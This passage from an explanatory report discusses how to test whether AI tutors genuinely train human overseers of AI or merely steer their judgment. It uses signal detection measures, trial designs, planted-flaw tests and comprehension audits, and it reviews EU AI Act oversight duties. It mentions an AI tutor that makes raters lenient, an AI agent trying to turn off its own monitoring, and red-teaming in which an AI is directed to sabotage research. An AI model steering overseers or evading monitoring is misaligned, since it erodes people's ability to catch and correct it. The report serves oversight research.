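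The close cases should stop the rater from learning too crude a rule. "Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1962" is false in the same way, because he won the chemistry prize in 1954 and the peace prize in 1962. But "John Bardeen won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1972" is true, although he also won it in 1956. A rater who had only learned to distrust claims about people with two prizes would reject it.

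The final set might include "The United Kingdom joined the European Economic Community in 1975". It joined in 1973 and held a referendum in 1975 on whether to stay. A rater who catches the Pauling sentence but passes this one has learned to check only prizes, so the next session should start with other kinds of dates.

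## How can one test whether an overseer has learned or been steered?

To tell learning from steering, a tester has to measure separately how well an overseer distinguishes flawed work from sound work and how readily they call any work flawed. In signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, these measures are called sensitivity and response bias. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

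### Sensitivity and bias

The theory assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion in the rater. Flawed items tend to arouse more than sound ones, but the levels for each group form a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The rater flags every item that arouses suspicion above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the rater sets the threshold.

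d′ = z(share of flawed items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5, z(84%) is about 1, z(31%) is about -0.5, and z(16%) is about -1.

Suppose that before tutoring, a rater flags 69% of flawed items and 31% of sound ones. Sensitivity is 0.5 − (−0.5), or about 1.0. After lessons from tutor A, the rates are 84% and 16%, and sensitivity doubles to about 2.0. After lessons from tutor B, the rates are 84% and 50%. The rater catches as many flaws as with tutor A, but sensitivity is 1 − 0, still about 1.0, because the rater has only become more willing to flag items. Tutor C has the opposite effect on that willingness, making the rater more lenient.

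| | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Sensitivity | Accuracy if 80% of items are flawed | Accuracy if 50% are flawed | Accuracy if 20% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tutoring | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| After tutor A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| After tutor B | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| After tutor C | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 57% | 67% | 77% |

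Accuracy alone can hide steering. On a test where 80% of the items are flawed, tutor B raises accuracy from 69% to 77% without teaching the rater to tell good work from bad. Tutor C is more worrying in practice because most ordinary work is sound. On ordinary work, it would raise accuracy by eight points while increasing the share of flaws that raters miss from 31% to 50%.

A change in bias can be justified. If missing a flaw does far more harm than rejecting a good answer, an employer may want raters to flag more answers. But the employer should then tell raters so, rather than leave the tutor to set the threshold through its choice of lessons.

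Sensitivity also helps interpret mixed results. Suppose a lesson raises the rater's hit rate from 69% to 84% and their false-alarm rate from 31% to 36%. Sensitivity has risen from 1.0 to about 1.35, but the threshold has also moved, so the tutor both taught and steered.

Estimating these figures precisely takes a fair number of items. With 50 flawed and 50 sound ones, a measured sensitivity (d′) of 1.0 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 1.5. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, moving the threshold can change the measured sensitivity even though the rater has learned nothing. Asking for a probability with each verdict largely avoids this problem. The tester can then calculate how often the rater gives a randomly chosen flawed item a higher probability of being flawed than a randomly chosen sound one. This rate is about 76% at a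 sensitivity of 1.0 and 92% at 2.0, wherever the rater puts the threshold.

Better information can also raise sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across systems. A rater who gets a better search tool between two tests may therefore improve without learning anything, so both tests have to use the same tools.

### A shift that the totals hide

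Steering that depends on a feature of the items can still go undetected when sensitivity and bias are measured separately. The lopsided lesson, for example, taught the rater to trust exact dates. The invented results below show how this rater might do on a fairer test, in which exact and vague sentences are each half true and half false.

| Sentences | False ones flagged | True ones flagged | Sensitivity |
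|---|---|---|---|
| With an exact date | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Vague | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
| All together | 67% | 33% | 0.9 |

The rater now passes half of the false sentences with exact dates, including the Curie sentence. The combined results still look almost the same as before tutoring. Accuracy has fallen by two points, which could easily be chance, and the rater is no more lenient overall.

A tester who suspects that dates matter can separate the results this way. Without a specific suspicion, the tester could check whether any feature, such as length, confident wording or a citation, predicts approval of equally true sentences more strongly after the lesson than before. If the tester checks many features, some will seem to matter by chance, so the tester would have to confirm each of those on new items.

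### Comparing different kinds of practice

A rater's scores before and after a lesson don't show what the lesson contributed, since practice alone might have done as much. Trattner's protocol for trials with people who check claims deals with this by randomly assigning them to four kinds of practice:

- With answer-first AI, people see the AI's verdict and explanation before they judge.
- With evidence-first AI, they see evidence and give an initial verdict, and only then see the AI's verdict and explanation.
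- In active practice, they check similar claims without AI.
- In the group with no additional practice, they spend the same time on something unrelated.

Everyone judges some claims without AI at the start. Straight after practice, people in the two AI groups judge new claims, with the AI randomly on for some and off for others. After a delay of, for example, 7 to 14 days, all four groups judge more new claims without AI. Researchers may allow ordinary resources such as web search, but every group must have the same ones. Some of the final claims resemble those from practice, while others come from a different field but require the same way of checking.

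Trattner defines the Epistemic Transfer Effect as the difference between two groups' scores on the delayed test, and the Tool-Removal Cost as the difference between people's scores with the AI on and with it off, measured straight after practice.

In his invented example, delayed scores are 70% after practice with or without AI and 60% after no additional practice. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is therefore +10 points compared with no practice and zero compared with active practice without AI. The Tool-Removal Cost is the 20 points that the AI adds while it is on. A company selling the AI could truthfully advertise the 10-point gain, but an employer who has already set aside an hour for training should use the comparison with active practice, where the AI adds no gain.

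Trattner acknowledges that the name "Tool-Removal Cost" is a little misleading. A value of 20 points means that the AI is useful when it is on. A high value is not by itself a sign of dependence, because people may have learned a great deal and still do better with the AI. A statistically insignificant difference on the delayed test also does not show that two groups learned equally. Trattner asks researchers to decide beforehand on the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and to call the groups equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

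His own illustration shows how hard it is to meet these standards. In it, 552 US adults practised on ten health claims with answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or sources alone. A median of eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without the AI. The odds of a correct verdict were about 21% lower in the evidence-first group than in the answer-first group (95% confidence interval from 38% lower to 0.2% higher). If people learned more by judging first, one would expect the odds to be higher, but chance could explain the difference, and the groups also received different amounts of feedback. Every group practised, so the study can't show whether anyone learned. It can't properly measure Tool-Removal Cost either, because the AI was always on for the first four claims of that test and off for the last four, when people may have been tired.

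The AI in that study was also always right, and Trattner notes that such a study cannot show how people respond to a fallible adviser. He recommends varying whether the advice is correct. To test a tutor, researchers would replace the AI conditions with lessons, keep the other two groups, and calculate the transfer effect separately for sensitivity and bias. Trattner's suggested outcomes already partly cover this. One of them, discernment, is the difference between how credible people find true claims and how credible they find false ones.

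### Three tests for steering

Three further tests follow from what steering is. They are proposals, since no one appears to have run them on tutored overseers.

Researchers could randomly assign raters to tutors from different developers, assign a further group to practise without a tutor, and have everyone judge the same new items. If each tutor teaches real skill, the groups should move towards the correct verdicts and so towards each other. If one tutor's pupils approve certain outputs much more often than the other groups do, the choice of tutor is affecting the verdict. With 100 raters per tutor, a gap of about 14 percentage points on a single item would be unlikely to arise by chance.

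This test also works where no one knows the right answer. If two tutors' pupils disagree about which reply to a grieving user is kinder, at least one tutor has influenced what its pupils value or notice. The test cannot show which tutor is at fault, and one of them may have drawn attention to something that matters. It also cannot detect an influence that all the tutors share. Comparing their pupils with the practice-only group would reveal a shift in a shared direction, but on a question without a known answer, that shift could equally be learning.

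A second test checks whether raters drift towards their tutor's errors, as people did in Vicente and Matute's experiments with a biased AI. Researchers would first have the tutor judge a large set of items with known answers, then select the ones it got wrong. After the lessons, raters would judge some of these selected items, none of which they had seen before.

Suppose that raters who only practised misjudge 30% of the items the tutor gets wrong, and the tutor's pupils misjudge 45%. If the pupils do at least as well as the practice-only group on comparable items that the tutor gets right, the tutor has probably passed on its mistakes. If instead both groups misjudge 30% of the items the tutor gets wrong, while another tutor's pupils misjudge 20% of them, the first tutor has failed to teach something it doesn't know, which is a reason to choose a different tutor but isn't steering.

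The drift test would miss the lopsided lesson, because that tutor marked every sentence correctly and so made no errors for the raters to copy.

Planted flaws could reveal some steering of this kind. A team with no connection to the tutor would take sound outputs and add one flaw to each, such as a wrong unit, a false citation or a missing caveat. Half of the raters would judge the original and half the altered version. The tutor must never learn which kinds of flaw the team planted, and its learner model must exclude the raters' verdicts on these items. If raters taught by the tutor catch more of the flaws it covered but fewer of the others than raters who only practised, the lessons have narrowed what they look for.

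Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, already recommend that software engineers diagnose planted bugs without AI, and that clinicians review patient charts containing planted errors. The additional step here is to keep the flaws secret from the tutor. This method is limited because people can plant only the flaws they think of, and a planted flaw may be easier to notice than one that an AI produced itself and explained plausibly.

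All three tests are poor at finding steering that affects only rare cases. If a tutor has made raters lenient about a type of output that appears once in a thousand, a random test of 300 items has about a 26% chance of including even one example, and measuring the change would take dozens. Testers would have to seek out these cases, so they would need to suspect already where the problem is. The rare cases may also be the ones that matter most, such as an AI agent trying to turn off its own monitoring.

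The steering may also affect only a few people, as in Williams and Carroll's simulations, so testers should look at the spread of individual results as well as the average. They should retest the raters who appear to have changed most, because some large changes on a single short test will be due to chance.

### Making people explain their work

An overseer can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, so some researchers want institutions to test understanding directly. Lin and colleagues argue that every job overseeing AI has a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding a person needs to retain for their oversight to be meaningful. It requires three abilities, and strength in one doesn't make up for lacking another. The overseer must be able to check more than whether an output sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to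 stop and escalate.

Overseers can meet the threshold without being able to do the AI's job. A programmer, for instance, doesn't need to remember a language's syntax but must understand the assumptions a program depends on and how it could fail. This distinction is sensible for tutoring because teaching someone to check work may take less time than teaching them to produce it.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold. Routine work can hide the loss until something unusual happens and no one can work out what went wrong. This is plausible, but their position paper gives no measurements that locate such a point. In the studies of tutoring and assistance, people's scores varied by degrees. An employer would probably have to set a pass mark based on how many missed flaws it can tolerate, as with any other professional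 exam.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure for companies that build the most advanced AI. An independent auditor picks and studies a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained. At short notice, the staff responsible then attend a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they handled unexpected results. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers.

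At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. No one has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause that work and any release that depends on it until the staff show that they understand it. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

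Auditing a sample is enough to find a widespread problem. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would also need to look for warning signs. Bodkin and colleagues suggest tracking how much people review. In their analysis of open-source AI projects, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Comments are an indirect measure of attention and an even weaker measure of understanding.

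No company has tried the audits yet. Staff might cram for them, but the short notice should limit this, and auditors are supposed to ask what people understood when they approved the work. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may also be reluctant to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a system in which the company can't choose its auditor.

The audits can also miss steering because their grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures of understanding. A team could learn an AI tutor's argument that a certain safety test is sufficient, explain it perfectly without help, and pass even if the argument is wrong. An auditor who prepared with the same AI might also find the argument convincing.

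Auditors could partly correct for this by asking what would have changed the team's mind. A rater who rejected the Curie sentence should be able to say that a record of a 1911 physics prize would have changed their verdict. A rater who answers that claims about prizes are usually wrong has reached the right verdict through a bad rule. Auditors could also use oversight red-teaming, a test that Bodkin and colleagues attribute to Chan and colleagues. In this test, an organisation directs an AI to sabotage the organisation's research and sees whether any person or automated check detects it. As proposed, the test mainly covers automated checks, but it could test people as well.

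### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but these duties do not apply yet. Bauer explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), and override or stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority.

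The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

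Since February 2025, a broader duty in Article 4 has required organisations that provide or use any AI system to attend to their staff's AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy, but now they must take measures to support its development and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

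The Act may not cover many of the raters who help to train AI. It exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so it probably exempts the work of raters whose verdicts shape an unreleased model. It will cover a bank employee who checks an AI's credit decisions.

None of these articles requires an exam. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can see that a company appointed an overseer and provided training, but not whether the overseer is capable. A company could therefore satisfy an inspector with a certificate from a course that taught nothing, or from one that steered its staff. Trattner presents his measures as recommendations, not legal duties. Still, results from unaided tests would be much better evidence of competence than attendance records, and a company could start collecting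 those results before 2027.

### Cost and the pace of change

Testing one person thoroughly takes a long time. The fact-checkers in the DeepMind study judged between 13 and 25 sentences an hour, so a test of 100 sentences would take about four to eight hours, and a trial needs one test before the lessons and another after. Testing a tutor takes much less of each person's time than certifying each rater. If 200 raters each spend one or two hours judging 20 items, they provide 4,000 verdicts. But the items must be varied because, as Trattner warns, more verdicts on the same few claims can't make up for having too few claims.

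Employers can also spread a test over ordinary work. If 5% of the 400 items a rater judges each week have known answers, the rater completes a 100-item test in five weeks without setting aside extra time. The known-answer items have to look like the others, or raters will take more care over them.

Comprehension audits take more time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the company's staff, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. A leading AI company could easily spare that time, but it is far too much for checking a rater who marks sentences. For raters, a ten-minute conversation about a few recent verdicts might provide some of the benefit, though no one has tested this either.

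Running these tests quickly enough may be harder than paying for them. The audit pilot would take three months, and a trial that tests raters a month after their lessons would take nearly as long, including recruitment and analysis. By then the developer may have replaced the model under review, the tutor or both. A result for one version of a tutor is weak evidence of whether the next version steers people, so every major update needs at least a short test against the old version.

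When the model under review changes, testers can test raters on some errors from both the old model and the new one. If raters still catch the old errors but miss the new ones, they remember their lessons, but the lessons are out of date. If they miss both, they have forgotten their lessons or stopped taking care, and lessons about the new model may not help for long.

When tutoring cannot bring overseers up to standard in time, Lin and colleagues say that an organisation should redesign the system (for instance, by automating less), narrow the overseer's role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to a team that can handle it. They also want accountability to rest with whoever has control, so that a company cannot blame a rater for approving work that it knew the rater could not judge.
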